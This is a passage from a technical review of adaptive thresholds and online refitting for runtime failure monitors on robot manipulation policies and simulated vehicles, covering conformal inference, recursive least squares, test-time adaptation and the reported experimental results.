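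This calculation requires no assumptions about the data, so the cases can depend on each other, drift, or come from an adversary who knows the rule. The bound holds because errors are impossible at one extreme of the level, where the interval is infinite, and certain at the other. But the intervals at both extremes are useless, since the infinite one carries no information and the other is always wrong.

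### Large and small steps

The step size determines how quickly the level reacts. The table assumes a target and starting level of 0.1:

| Step γ | Level after one error | Errors in a row until the level is below 0 | Most errors above 10% of cases | Cases until the excess is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0991 | 112 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 0.005 | 0.0955 | 23 | 21 | 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 3 | 3 | 300 |

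The largest step gives the best bound, but large steps also make the level swing widely. With a step of 0.05, two errors in a row lower the level from 10% to 1%, and a third makes the interval infinite for the next seven cases. Forty correct intervals in a row would raise the level from 10% to 30%, making the next intervals much too narrow. The average error rate comes out right only because periods when the intervals are too wide offset periods when they are too narrow.

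A small step avoids these swings but reacts slowly. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts in their data. With much smaller steps, ACI behaved almost as if the level were fixed. Their analysis suggests that the best step grows with the square root of the rate at which the correct level moves, but a user rarely knows that rate in advance.

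### Moving the threshold only after safe runs

For an alarm, the rule can move the threshold itself instead of an error level, which is known as quantile tracking. Jadhav and colleagues do this with risk scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. After each successful run, they change the threshold τ to

τ + η(f − α)

where f is 1 if the run's highest score exceeded τ and 0 if it did not. With their target α of 0.1 and step η of 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. A failed run leaves it unchanged, because an alarm during a failed run is not a false alarm.

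The threshold falls when it is above 1, because no score can exceed it, and rises when it is below 0, because every score does. It therefore stays within a range of width 1 + η. With η = 0.05, the same addition shows that the number of false alarms differs from 10% of the successful runs by at most 1.05/0.05 = 21. After 1,000 successful runs, the false-alarm rate must be within 2.1 percentage points of the target.

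If the threshold also moved after failed runs, the rule would keep alarms at 10% of all runs. If 30 of 100 runs failed, a good monitor should raise about 30 correct alarms, but the rule would increase the threshold until only about ten runs triggered an alarm. The monitor could then catch at most a third of the failures.

Jadhav and colleagues measured this effect on the simulated tasks they had used to design their monitor. When they moved the threshold only after successful runs, the false-alarm rate was 8.2% and the monitor flagged 94.1% of failing runs by the time they ended. When they moved it after every run, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failing runs. If a third of the runs fail, the monitor in the second case raises an alarm in about 10% of all runs, which matches a target meant for successful runs only. Both detection rates include alarms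 that came too late to be of much use.

Across all six suites, the success-only rule gave false-alarm rates of 8.2% to 8.9%. The fixed threshold band of *SAFE*, which Jadhav and colleagues retrained for comparison, gave 8.2% to 23.2%. Before collecting any data, they predicted that the success-only rule would stay near its target and that other rules would not. The success-only rule stayed closer to its target than the bound requires, since the bound allows a gap of seven percentage points for a stream with 300 successful runs.

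The exception was the combination of dimmer light and recoloured objects, where the false-alarm rate was between 19% and 37%, depending on the suite. In these conditions, 45% to 78% of the runs failed, leaving only about 13 to 33 successful runs in each block of 60. Because the rule updates the threshold only after successful runs, the threshold had few opportunities to move.

The evidence on false alarms comes entirely from simulations with a single type of policy. The real robots had too few calibration runs for a 10% target, so Jadhav and colleagues set the alarm for a 50% target. They report no false-alarm rate for these robots.

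The step also has to suit the scale of the scores. If every safe run's highest score lies between 0.40 and 0.44, a single false alarm raises the threshold by more than the width of that range. The monitor then raises no alarms on safe runs, almost regardless of what happens in them, until enough of these runs have brought the threshold back down.

### What a correct average can hide

The addition works for any stretch of a stream, so the number of false alarms in a stretch can exceed 10% of its safe runs by at most 21. False alarms can still come in bursts. A stretch with 60 safe runs could have 27 false alarms, a rate of 45%, and in a stretch with 14 safe runs, every one could be a false alarm. An operator who gets 20 false alarms on the first dark evening of autumn may switch the monitor off, even if the rate for the year is exactly 10%.

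Jadhav and colleagues checked for such bursts by comparing the first 20 runs after each change with the next 40. Across five suites, the false-alarm rate was 9.9% to 11.7% in the first 20 runs and 9.1% to 10.0% in the next 40. However, these figures pool all types of change, and few of the successful runs come from the combined change, so the figures only partly reflect its much higher false-alarm rate.

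A useless score can satisfy this bound, just as it can with a conformal threshold. For example, a monitor might give every run a score of 0.5. Whenever the threshold drops below 0.5, the next safe run causes a false alarm and the threshold rises by 0.045. Nine runs without an alarm then bring it back to where it was. The monitor therefore raises an alarm on about 10% of safe runs and about 10% of failures.

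Monitors with the same false-alarm rate can therefore have very different detection rates, so a monitor that misses most failures can look well calibrated if only false alarms are counted. Jadhav and colleagues tested their success-only threshold with a frozen risk score and with one refitted after every run. On one suite, in runs 21 to 60 after a change, the false-alarm rate was 9.7% with the frozen score and 9.8% with the refitted one. But the frozen score flagged 38.9% of failing runs by the time they ended, compared with 91.5% for the refitted score.

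In principle, the rule can hold the miss rate instead, by lowering the threshold after a missed failure and raising it slightly after a detected one. The same bound then depends on the number of failures, which may take years to reach the hundreds. A single threshold can't hold both rates at chosen values unless the score separates safe from unsafe runs well enough.

A poor score leads to missed failures if the rule holds the false-alarm rate fixed, and can lead to false alarms if the rule holds something else fixed. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use ACI to set the margin of error around a vehicle's predicted safety. When the predictions get worse, the margin widens and the monitor warns more often, so the researchers expect ACI alone to catch more violations but also give more unnecessary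 warnings.

### Choosing the step during deployment

Since nobody knows the right step size in advance, a method can try several at once. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, they calculate the highest error level at which the interval would still have contained the true value, and penalise each copy for its distance from that level. At a 10% target, the penalty for a level that was too high, and so caused an error, is nine times the penalty for one that was too low by the same amount. Copies with small penalties gain weight, and the next interval uses the weighted average of all eight levels.

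Older penalties count for less than recent ones. After each case, the method also redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among the copies, so a copy that has long done badly can regain influence quickly. In a simulation where the jumps in the data suddenly became 20 times larger, the method soon moved to larger steps, and later back to smaller ones. An earlier method that gave old and recent performance similar weight was slow to increase its step and never reduced it again.

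The main improvement is a bound that holds over every stretch of a given length and depends on how much the correct level moves during that stretch. ACI's long-run average provides no such bound for individual stretches. The tradeoff is that the new method's long-run average can settle slightly off target, though Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples. The method also does slightly worse when conditions are stable, because its smallest step is still above zero. They tuned it for stretches of 500 cases, much longer than the 60-run blocks in the robot simulations.

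Decaying steps deal with the opposite problem, a threshold that keeps moving when nothing changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with a fixed step, even on perfectly stable data, the threshold returns infinitely often to values at which every prediction would be wrong, and to values at which none would. The proof relies on long streaks of unlucky cases, which are certain to occur eventually but can be extremely rare when the step is small. If the step shrinks at a suitable rate, such as t^(−0.6) for the t-th case, the threshold converges to the correct value. The probability of an error on each new case then approaches the target, as does the average error rate.

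They compared this decaying step with a fixed step of 0.05 on electricity demand in New South Wales, which drifts over time, and on shuffled photographs, which do not. Average coverage quickly reached 90% with both. Coverage at each moment, which they estimated from held-out cases, stayed close to 90% with the decaying step but swung widely with the fixed one. But averaged over windows of 1,000 cases, the fixed step looked steadier, because it followed every cluster of errors with overly wide intervals. An operator who tracks only a rolling average could therefore prefer the worse threshold.

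A decaying step weakens the worst-case bound. For scores between 0 and 1, the average error rate after 1,000 cases can be up to 12.6 percentage points off target, compared with 2.1 for a fixed step of 0.05. A decaying step also makes the threshold slow to react to a late change. By the 10,000th case, the step is only 0.004, so raising a threshold by 0.2 takes about 56 false alarms, compared with five at a fixed step of 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest returning to a larger step whenever a shift appears, and prove that the long-run bound still holds if these increases are rare enough and the steps never become too small. A shift detector could trigger the increase, and a false detection would only make the thresholds less stable for a while.

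*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) presents another method, for prediction models that learn from each new case. It recalculates old predictions with the updated model, so that all the scores used to set the threshold reflect the latest data. The prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage close to the target. The results are for regression, and a monitor using this method would have to store its old cases.

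### Late, rare and hidden outcomes

These rules assume that every relevant outcome is observed, but an alarm often prevents this by stopping the robot before anyone can see whether the run would have succeeded. The success-only rule needs these missing outcomes to raise the threshold. Successful runs without alarms still lower it, so the threshold can only fall, and the monitor stops more and more safe runs.

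If every stopped run counted as a false alarm, correct alarms would also raise the threshold and detection would collapse, as it did when the threshold moved after every run. A chatbot operator's feedback may have the opposite bias. Users complain when a guardrail refuses a harmless request but rarely report a harmless request that went through, so a threshold that moves only after complaints can only rise.

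In the robot simulations, alarms never stopped a run, so every outcome was available. Jadhav and colleagues also simulated missing outcomes, outcomes that came five runs late, and alarms that stopped half of the runs they flagged. But they changed only the labels that the risk score learned from, so these tests don't measure how the threshold or the false-alarm rate would change under those conditions.

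When outcomes are missing at random, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) divides the threshold step by the probability of observing the outcome. If that probability is 10%, each observed outcome moves the threshold ten times as far as it otherwise would, and cases without an outcome leave it unchanged. On average, the threshold then moves as it would with complete feedback.

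Dividing the step by the probability of observing an outcome makes the threshold move in larger jumps. With a basic step of 0.05 and outcomes for 10% of safe runs, one observed false alarm would raise the threshold by 0.45, almost half the scale. Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect in tests on share prices when they revealed only 10% of the true values. Dividing by the probability gave much wider intervals and similar coverage when the basic step was large. It improved coverage when the step was small, because the threshold would otherwise have moved too slowly.

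Zhao and colleagues state that the long-run error rate still converges to its target, whatever the data. This can hold only on average over which outcomes arrive, since the threshold doesn't move if none do. It also requires the probability of learning an outcome to be correct and above zero. If every alarm stops the run, the probability of learning whether an alarm was false is zero, which no weighting can correct. The operator would have to let some flagged runs continue, perhaps under close supervision, or have people judge afterwards whether the alarm was justified. If a random half of the flagged runs continued, each confirmed false alarm would count twice.

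A monitor can also request feedback when it is most uncertain. ConformalDAgger, from the same paper, trains a robot to imitate an expert and puts an interval around each action the robot predicts. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot requests an action from the expert and also uses it to recalibrate the interval. In a simulation, the expert switched to a new target location without notice. In that episode, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to about 60%, compared with about 30% for a method that requests input when several copies of the policy disagree. The share of expert actions outside the interval peaked at 40% and then settled at 20%, compared with 100% and 40% for the other method.

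A real robot arm wiping lines off a whiteboard also asked for more help after the expert changed from straight strokes to zigzags. But these tasks are short and the intervals restart in each episode, so a guarantee about the long-run average offers little assurance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite.

When a language model's guardrail gets feedback on few prompts, the main effect is that its false-alarm rate takes longer to approach the target. Suppose the target is 1% and reviewers label a random 1% of prompts. Dividing a basic step of 0.0005 by the 0.01 chance of review gives a step of 0.05 for each reviewed harmless prompt. Averaged over the random reviews, the number of false alarms can differ from the target by up to 1.05/0.0005 = 2,100. Getting the rate within half a percentage point of the target can therefore take 420,000 harmless prompts, of which reviewers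 must label about 4,200. A large service may receive that many prompts in a day, but a small one may change its model several times before it does.

Delay does less damage to the long-run average, as long as every outcome eventually arrives. With a delay of d safe runs, the threshold can overshoot while old outcomes are still coming in, and the last d outcomes are always missing from the count. For a step of 0.05, the same addition gives at most about 21 + 2d false alarms above the target, or 31 for a delay of five runs. Delay has a more serious effect on bursts. If outcomes arrive 100 safe runs late and a change in lighting pushes every safe run above the threshold, the operator gets 100 false alarms before the first one can raise the threshold.

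## Refitting the monitor's last layer from outcomes

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a bad ranking, so an update meant to fix the ranking has to change the risk score itself. Jadhav and colleagues update the score using the outcome of each run, which they already use to adjust the threshold.

### One linear layer

The monitor starts as a small network with two hidden layers, trained before deployment on runs under normal conditions. Each time the policy issues a batch of movements (a policy call), the network predicts whether the run will fail. After this training, the hidden layers stay fixed and turn the policy's activations into 128 features. Adding a constant and the elapsed fraction of the time limit gives a vector z of 130 numbers. The risk score is the weighted sum θ·z, and only the 130 weights in θ are still updated. The frozen monitor uses the original weights, θ̄, throughout.

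After run e, the new weights are the θ that minimises

Σₖ ρ^(e−k) · (1/nₖ) · Σ_c (yₖ − θ·z_c)² + a‖θ − θ̄‖² + δ‖θ‖²

The first sum covers every run k so far, and the second covers the nₖ policy calls c in that run. The outcome yₖ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the squared term is the gap between score and outcome. The other parts have one job each:

- Dividing by nₖ gives every run the same total weight. Otherwise failing runs would dominate, because they last longer.
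- The discount ρ shrinks the weight of older runs. At 0.999, the value chosen for every suite, a run from 60 runs ago still has 94% of its original weight.
- The anchor a penalises any distance from the original weights. With few outcomes, the monitor therefore ranks runs much as it did before deployment.
- The ridge δ, set to 0.001, pulls all weights very slightly towards zero, which keeps the calculation stable.

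This is recursive least squares with exponential forgetting, a standard tool of signal processing, plus the anchor. It needs no stored runs, because two running sums contain everything the fit requires:

A_e = ρA_{e−1} + (1/n_e) Σ_c z_c z_cᵀ

b_e = ρb_{e−1} + (y_e/n_e) Σ_c z_c

The matrix A records which features occur together, and the vector b records which features accompany failure. The new weights are (A_e + (a + δ)I)⁻¹(b_e + aθ̄), where I is the identity matrix. Computing them requires solving one system of 130 linear equations after each run.

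A case with a single weight shows how the anchor works. Suppose the only feature is +1 throughout some runs and −1 throughout the others. Before deployment, +1 went with failure, and the original weight is 0.5. Then conditions change so that every run with −1 fails and every run with +1 succeeds, in equal numbers. The new outcomes alone would give a weight of −0.5. Leaving out the discount and the ridge, the weight after n new runs is 0.5(a − n)/(a + n):

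| New runs | Weight with a = 10 | Weight with a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 40 | −0.30 | 0.21 |
| 100 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 400 | −0.48 | −0.30 |

The anchor counts as much as *a* runs of evidence for the old weight. While the weight is positive, the monitor scores safe runs above failing ones, and the ranking becomes correct only once *n* exceeds *a*. Runs recorded before the change delay this further. If the sums contained 100 runs that supported the old weight, the ranking with *a* = 10 would become correct after 110 new runs instead of ten. A discount should shorten that delay.

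### Results in simulation

The simulated robot performed tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household manipulation, controlled by SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy. Every 60 runs, the conditions changed without notice. The light dimmed, objects changed colour, the camera moved, or the robot showed wear (its fingers lost friction or its movements became weaker). In some 60-run blocks, light and colours changed together.

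Jadhav and colleagues designed the learner on one suite of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial. For each of five other suites they chose the features and two settings on separate development runs, locked them, and opened the test results once. They had committed in advance to comparing the refitted monitor with the frozen one and with "detect-and-reset", which refits the whole network and the threshold on recent runs whenever a drift test fires. The table gives the AUROC within tasks for runs 21 to 60 after each change:

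| Suite | Frozen | Detect-and-reset | Refitted | Refitted minus frozen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (primary test) | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 | +0.030 (−0.0004 to 0.063) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 | +0.050 (0.017 to 0.081) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 | +0.021 (0.005 to 0.037) |
| Spatial, new seeds | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 | +0.033 (0.011 to 0.056) |
| Spatial, own policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 | −0.008 (−0.028 to 0.010) |
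| Spatial (used for design) | 0.705 | 0.654 | 0.750 | +0.046 (0.016 to 0.079) |

The refitted monitor did better than the frozen one on four of the five test suites, but the gains are small. An improvement of 0.03 means that the monitor correctly orders three more of every 100 pairs of failing and safe runs. The primary test passed its one-sided criterion (p = 0.026), although the two-sided interval just reaches zero. Three of the five suites also reuse the design suite's tasks, so the suites are not fully independent.

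The suite with no gain used a version of SmolVLA that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Gains also varied by type of change. On LIBERO-10, refitting lowered the AUROC by 0.047 when objects changed colour and raised it by 0.065 when the light dimmed. On Spatial with new seeds, the largest gain, 0.129, came when both changed at once. These are single estimates without intervals, so they show at most that the benefit is uneven.

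### Results on recorded runs of real arms

The second test used 434 recorded runs of small SO-101 robot arms controlled by four policies. A human had labelled each run as a success or failure. Jadhav and colleagues fed the recorded observations back through the policy that produced them, to recompute the activations a live monitor would have read. They used a task only if the recomputed movements differed from the recorded ones by a median of 2° or less. Each stream began with one task and then switched without warning to another task or policy version. The learner kept the settings that had been fixed on LIBERO-10.

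| Policy (runs) | Frozen | Full reset at the switch | Retrained every 20 runs | Refitted | Refitted minus frozen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA (75) | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.656 | +0.163 (0.046 to 0.272) |
| π0.5 (120) | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.616 | +0.064 (0.016 to 0.116) |
| π0 (149) | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.688 | +0.106 (0.061 to 0.145) |
| MolmoAct 2 (90) | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.666 | +0.150 (0.040 to 0.259) |
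| All four, equally weighted | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.656 | +0.121 (0.077 to 0.162) |

The researchers fixed the comparisons with the frozen monitor in advance for π0.5, π0 and MolmoAct 2. For SmolVLA, they committed the protocol about two hours after opening the first result, so that comparison is exploratory. The SmolVLA figures shown come from a later rerun that gave every monitor the same inputs. The pooled row and the reset and retraining columns are also exploratory. Over all four policies, the refitted monitor led the full reset by 0.044 (0.018 to 0.068) and retraining by 0.031 (0.007 to 0.054).

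The reset in this table had an unfair advantage because it was given the exact time of the switch. Detect-and-reset had to detect the switch, and its drift test fired only for SmolVLA, so it scored exactly the same as the frozen monitor for the other three policies.

The gain from refitting builds up over time. In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted and frozen monitors both averaged 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the refitted monitor averaged 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Refitting also did more than restore performance lost at the switch. For π0, the frozen monitor ranked about as well after the switch (0.581) as before it (0.582), so refitting improved a monitor that was already mediocre before the switch.

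### Why starting again did worse

Old data remained useful after conditions changed in these experiments. Detect-and-reset ranked below even the frozen monitor on all six simulated suites. The test fired late, by a median of 17 runs on the design suite, but this explains only part of the poor ranking. When Jadhav and colleagues returned only the last layer to its original weights at the true moment of every change, the AUROC still fell by 0.020 to 0.094 on the five test suites and by 0.030 on the real runs.

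Another check fitted the last layer to outcomes from a single condition, about 30 per fit, including runs that came later in that condition. The refitted monitor ranked below the frozen one on four of five suites. Thirty outcomes from the same condition were apparently less useful than a larger number from mixed conditions, which suggests that failures share some signs across conditions such as dim light and a moved camera.

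That would also explain why the discount hardly mattered. Turning it off changed the AUROC by at most 0.004 on any suite, and on the real runs, forgetting ten times faster changed it by 0.001. But the simulated streams lasted only about 420 to 540 runs after the warm-up. At ρ = 0.999, even the oldest of these outcomes keeps more than half its weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monitor should forget over years of use. It also didn't include a case like the invented one above, where a sign of failure becomes a sign of success.

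The group's first learner trained the whole network during deployment, not just the last layer. It used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. Over a development stream, its hidden weights moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. It never ranked clearly above the frozen monitor, and on the real runs it trailed the refitted last layer by 0.096 (0.062 to 0.130). These results are evidence only against this way of training the whole network. A variant that also learned to forecast reached 0.775 on Spatial with new seeds, above the refitted layer's 0.752, though it scored only 0.708 on the design suite.

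The anchor mattered most where outcomes were scarce. On the real runs, with a few dozen outcomes after each switch, removing it lowered performance by 0.033 (0.011 to 0.054). Too strong an anchor was worse. Raising a from 10 to 100 shrank the pooled gain over the frozen monitor from 0.121 to 0.043 and eliminated the gain for π0.5. As the one-weight example shows, a few dozen runs can't outweigh an anchor worth 100.

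### Wrong, missing and late outcomes

The learner assumes a correct label after every run. Jadhav and colleagues tested what happens without one by altering the outcomes that reached the last layer:

| Outcomes | Change in AUROC, five simulated suites | Change in AUROC, real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | −0.020 to −0.005 | −0.014 |
| 20% wrong | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |
| Half missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
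| Five runs late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |
| Half of alarmed runs stopped | −0.004 to +0.006 | not tested |

In simulation, wrong outcomes did the most harm. Flipping a fifth of the outcomes lowered ranking quality on every suite, and on two suites the interval for the drop excluded zero. Missing or late outcomes had no clear effect. On the real runs, missing half the outcomes did more harm than flipping a fifth, because there were so few to begin with. Each check used a single random seed, and the choice of seed alone can change a value by about 0.03, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single value.

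Random errors are also the mildest kind. If a fifth of labels flip at random, a group of runs that fails 90% of the time appears to fail 74% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 26% of the time. The difference shrinks, but the first group still appears more likely to fail. But if a tired operator regularly marks one kind of failure as a success, the monitor will learn that this kind is safe. The experiments did not include such errors.

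### What refitting costs

When conditions have not changed, refitting makes the monitor slightly worse. On the real arms, before any switch, the refitted monitor averaged 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62. The offline probe from *SAFE*, which the researchers trained for comparison, reached 0.68. In simulation, the refitted monitor trailed the frozen one on four of the five suites before the first change, by up to 0.038. A few noisy outcomes add little to a monitor that was just fitted on the same task. An operator who expects long stable periods would therefore be accepting a slightly worse monitor for a benefit that may come late.

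Simpler methods also outperformed the anchored online layer on several suites. The same layer without an anchor, with its sums first fitted on the warm-up runs, had a higher AUROC on four of the five test suites, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only on LIBERO-Plus, and barely. On the real runs, its AUROC was 0.029 lower. Applying recursive least squares directly to the inputs, without the trained hidden layers, did better than the anchored layer by 0.022 to 0.057 on three suites and worse on two.

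Some of the monitors that beat the refitted one need no outcomes. A novelty score, which measures how far a run's features lie from those of earlier successes, reached 0.805 on LIBERO-Goal against 0.748 for the refitted monitor, but only 0.663 against 0.736 on LIBERO-10. A measure of whether the policy's successive batches of movements agree with each other beat the refitted monitor by 0.087 on LIBERO-Goal but trailed it by 0.061 on the suite with the group's own policy. No monitor led on every suite, so an operator would have to test several on the robot being monitored.

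The monitor needs little computing power. On one processor core of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, it scored a policy call in a median of 2.18 milliseconds, and calls come half a second apart. Its memory stayed at 1.0 megabyte, whereas retraining on all stored outcomes needed 5.5 megabytes by the end of the test stream and took up to 13.8 seconds per refit.

No robot has yet run with this monitor switched on, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Replay is a fair test of ranking as long as the monitor doesn't intervene, but a live alarm would change what happens next. The replay also expressed elapsed time as a fraction of each task's longest recorded run, which nobody knows in advance, although removing this input made almost no difference. An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. On LIBERO-10, the refitted monitor flagged 48% of failing runs before the time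 of the task's shortest success, compared with 39% for the frozen one, but nobody measured whether a person could still have prevented those failures.

### Other monitors that learn from labels

Other kinds of fault detector use the same mathematics. *Recursive-ARX for Grid-Edge Fault Detection* (2025) uses least squares with a forgetting factor to predict a power grid's next measurement from the preceding ones. The forgetting factor gives recent data more weight because the detector has to react quickly. The next measurement shows how good the prediction was, so nobody has to label the data, whereas a robot's failure monitor gets only one label per run, which a person usually has to supply.

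According to Jadhav and colleagues, *Continuous Online Fault Detection for Mobile Robots via Adaptive Edge Models* (Levy, Verstaevel and colleagues, 2026) uses recursive least squares to adapt a distilled fault detector (a small model trained to imitate a larger one) online, which restores the detector after previously unseen mechanical wear. This is the method most similar to refitting the last layer, but it detects faults in the robot's hardware instead of a learned policy's failures at its task.

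*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) refits a monitor's readout in one batch. The monitor reads the internal states of a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. The world model stays fixed, and only the readout, which has 33,985 parameters, learns from labelled runs. On three new simulated tasks, the readout trained on other tasks had an average AUROC of 0.649. Further training on 35 labelled runs per task raised this to 0.742, still below the 0.836 on familiar tasks. Training on the same runs raised the AUROC of one of the two *SAFE* probes from 0.571 to 0.692 but lowered that of the other, a recurrent network, from 0.544 to 0.474, so more labels do not guarantee a better ranking if the model trained on them is unsuitable.

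On real robots the improvements look much larger:

| Robot and number of runs | Readout from simulation | Refitted on the robot's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| PIPER X, 100 | 0.727 | 0.957 |
| SO-101, 70 | 0.578 | 0.829 |
| Franka, 778 | 0.516 | 0.758 |

These figures are not comparable with the gains of 0.06 to 0.16 above. Pei and colleagues divided each set of runs into parts and scored each part with a readout trained on the others, so some readouts were trained on runs recorded after the ones they scored. An operator who has just changed the task has no such runs. For PIPER X and SO-101, the score also comes from the end of the run, when a failure may already be visible. The Franka figure pools 13 tasks, so a readout can gain by identifying which tasks are hard. The results do support the conclusion that the fixed features still carried information about failure on a new robot, and that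 a small readout could extract it.

Refitting may help less for guardrail probes on language models, because the model updates that Shire and Kim studied hardly harmed the ranking. A new kind of attack could harm the ranking more, but the operator would then need people to label examples of it.

### Adapting without outcomes

Labels are expensive, so many researchers have tried to do without them. Test-time adaptation updates a classifier using only the inputs it receives. Tent, a well-known method, makes the network more confident in its own predictions. This can help for a while after conditions shift. But when a prediction is wrong, the update makes the network more confident in the error, and the next update reinforces it further.

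Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested continual adaptation on sequences of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption, such as blur or noise, gradually gave way to another. At the medium difficulty level, an image classifier that never adapted was right 17.3% of the time, while Tent averaged 1.4%. All but one of the recent methods they tested did worse than the unadapted classifier, and that one also did worse when they applied it to a vision transformer, a different type of network. Their own baseline restored the original weights after every 1,000 updates. It averaged 38.9% at the medium level and matched or beat every earlier method.

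Some newer methods avoid long-term collapse, but not all of them do. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran 13 existing methods and combinations on the same benchmark in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. Five stayed above the unadapted classifier at all three levels of difficulty, and the other eight fell below it on at least one. PALM, published in 2025, scored 1.6% on the easiest level, where the unadapted classifier scored 33.9%.

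Resets have drawbacks here too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each periodic reset, and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. Lim and colleagues instead reset only the layers nearest the output, and only when predictions concentrate on fewer classes than usual. On the hardest level, this gave 22.2% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for the same method with full resets at fixed intervals.

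Resets rescued these classifiers but harmed the robot monitor, probably because the classifiers trained without labels and the monitor trained on outcomes. Without labels, errors compound and a reset removes them, whereas with outcomes each run can correct the last, so a reset mostly removes useful evidence. A pull towards the original weights also matters far more without labels. Press and colleagues found that one method's accuracy on the medium level was 35.4% with such a pull and 1.1% without it. Lim and colleagues reran the test and found a smaller gap, 39.2% against 19.0%. For the robot monitor, removing the pull never lowered AUROC by more than 0.038.

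All of these tests measured the accuracy of image classifiers, and nobody has run an equivalent test on a robot's failure monitor over such long streams. The same danger applies in principle, because a monitor trained on its own scores would learn from every missed failure as if it were a safe run. Pashami, Nilsson and colleagues describe this problem in industrial monitoring, where detectors that learn online without labels can come to treat rare anomalies as normal. Label-free adaptation is still attractive when faults are rare and a machine is new. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2025) proposes it for industrial systems early in their deployment, before anyone has collected representative data. At that stage, the operator also has few labelled faults for checking whether the adapted detector still catches faults.

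## Adding new models or accepted regions for new conditions

Refitting a layer changes weights that the monitor may need again when earlier conditions return. A monitor can instead keep what it has learned and add to it. Some monitors store several models and switch between them as conditions change. Others store a set of accepted internal states of the network they watch, and extend the set when safe cases fall outside it.

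### Forecasting how close a vehicle comes to danger

Lin and colleagues add models to a monitor that forecasts whether a vehicle is about to break a safety rule. They forecast danger directly because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. They illustrate this with a small neural network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The system counts as safe if the pole stays within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps.

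One cart-pole experiment varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, with 100 simulations of each setting. In many settings, the motion would have been very unlikely in the training environment, yet the pole and cart stayed well within their limits, so an alarm for unfamiliar motion would have gone off when nothing was wrong. On average, the controller handled lighter and heavier poles, but it did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths.

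The vehicle monitor works in six steps:

1. A neural network, the forecaster, predicts the vehicle's next five states from its last five. Each state consists of position, speed and heading.
2. The monitor finds where the predicted path comes closest to an obstacle and subtracts the required clearance from that distance. The result, the robustness value, is negative if the path would break the rule.
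3. The monitor raises an alarm if the robustness value is below a margin of error, which adaptive conformal inference sets from past forecast errors.
4. Five steps later, the vehicle's real path gives the true robustness value. If the forecast missed it by more than a fixed limit, the monitor saves the ten states involved.
5. K-means clustering, which groups similar items around central points, sorts the saved stretches. Each group with a large enough share of poor forecasts gets its own forecaster, a copy of the original with further training on that group.
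6. From then on, the monitor picks a forecaster at every step by finding the group that best fits the vehicle's latest states. The original forecaster stays in the set.

Suppose the required clearance is 0.3 metres and the predicted path is 0.5 metres from a wall at its closest point. The robustness value is then 0.2 metres, so a margin of 0.25 metres triggers an alarm but a margin of 0.1 metres does not. Poor forecasts widen the margin, so better ones should reduce false alarms.

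Nobody has to label anything, because the vehicle's own path shows how good each forecast was, unless an alarm makes the car brake.

### Results for two simulated vehicles

In the first study, a small car drives round a square corridor 1.5 metres wide. Its controller steers using 21 lidar rays, which measure the distance to the walls. Lin and colleagues removed three or five of the rays, or added random noise to the readings. In the second study, a race car shares a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, although its controller was trained with only one.

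The table gives averages over ten trials for the most severe version of each change. Every monitor in it uses the adaptive margin. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the warning time cannot exceed five steps.

| Change | Detection rate, without and with added forecasters | Precision, without and with | Warning time in steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | 0.56, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.76 | 3.11, 4.75 |
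| Noisy rays | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.79 | 4.80, 4.89 |
| Five other vehicles | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.54, 0.59 | 4.88, 4.93 |

With noisy rays, the added forecasters mainly removed false alarms. By these averages, they cut false alarms from about 61 to 26 per 100 violations. For the race car, the number fell only from about 83 to 68, and two in five alarms were still false.

With five rays missing, the added forecasters reduced misses from 44 to 6 per 100 violations but raised false alarms from about 5 to 30. Most operators would probably accept that trade-off. Precision varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10, so the fall in precision is less certain than the rise in the detection rate.

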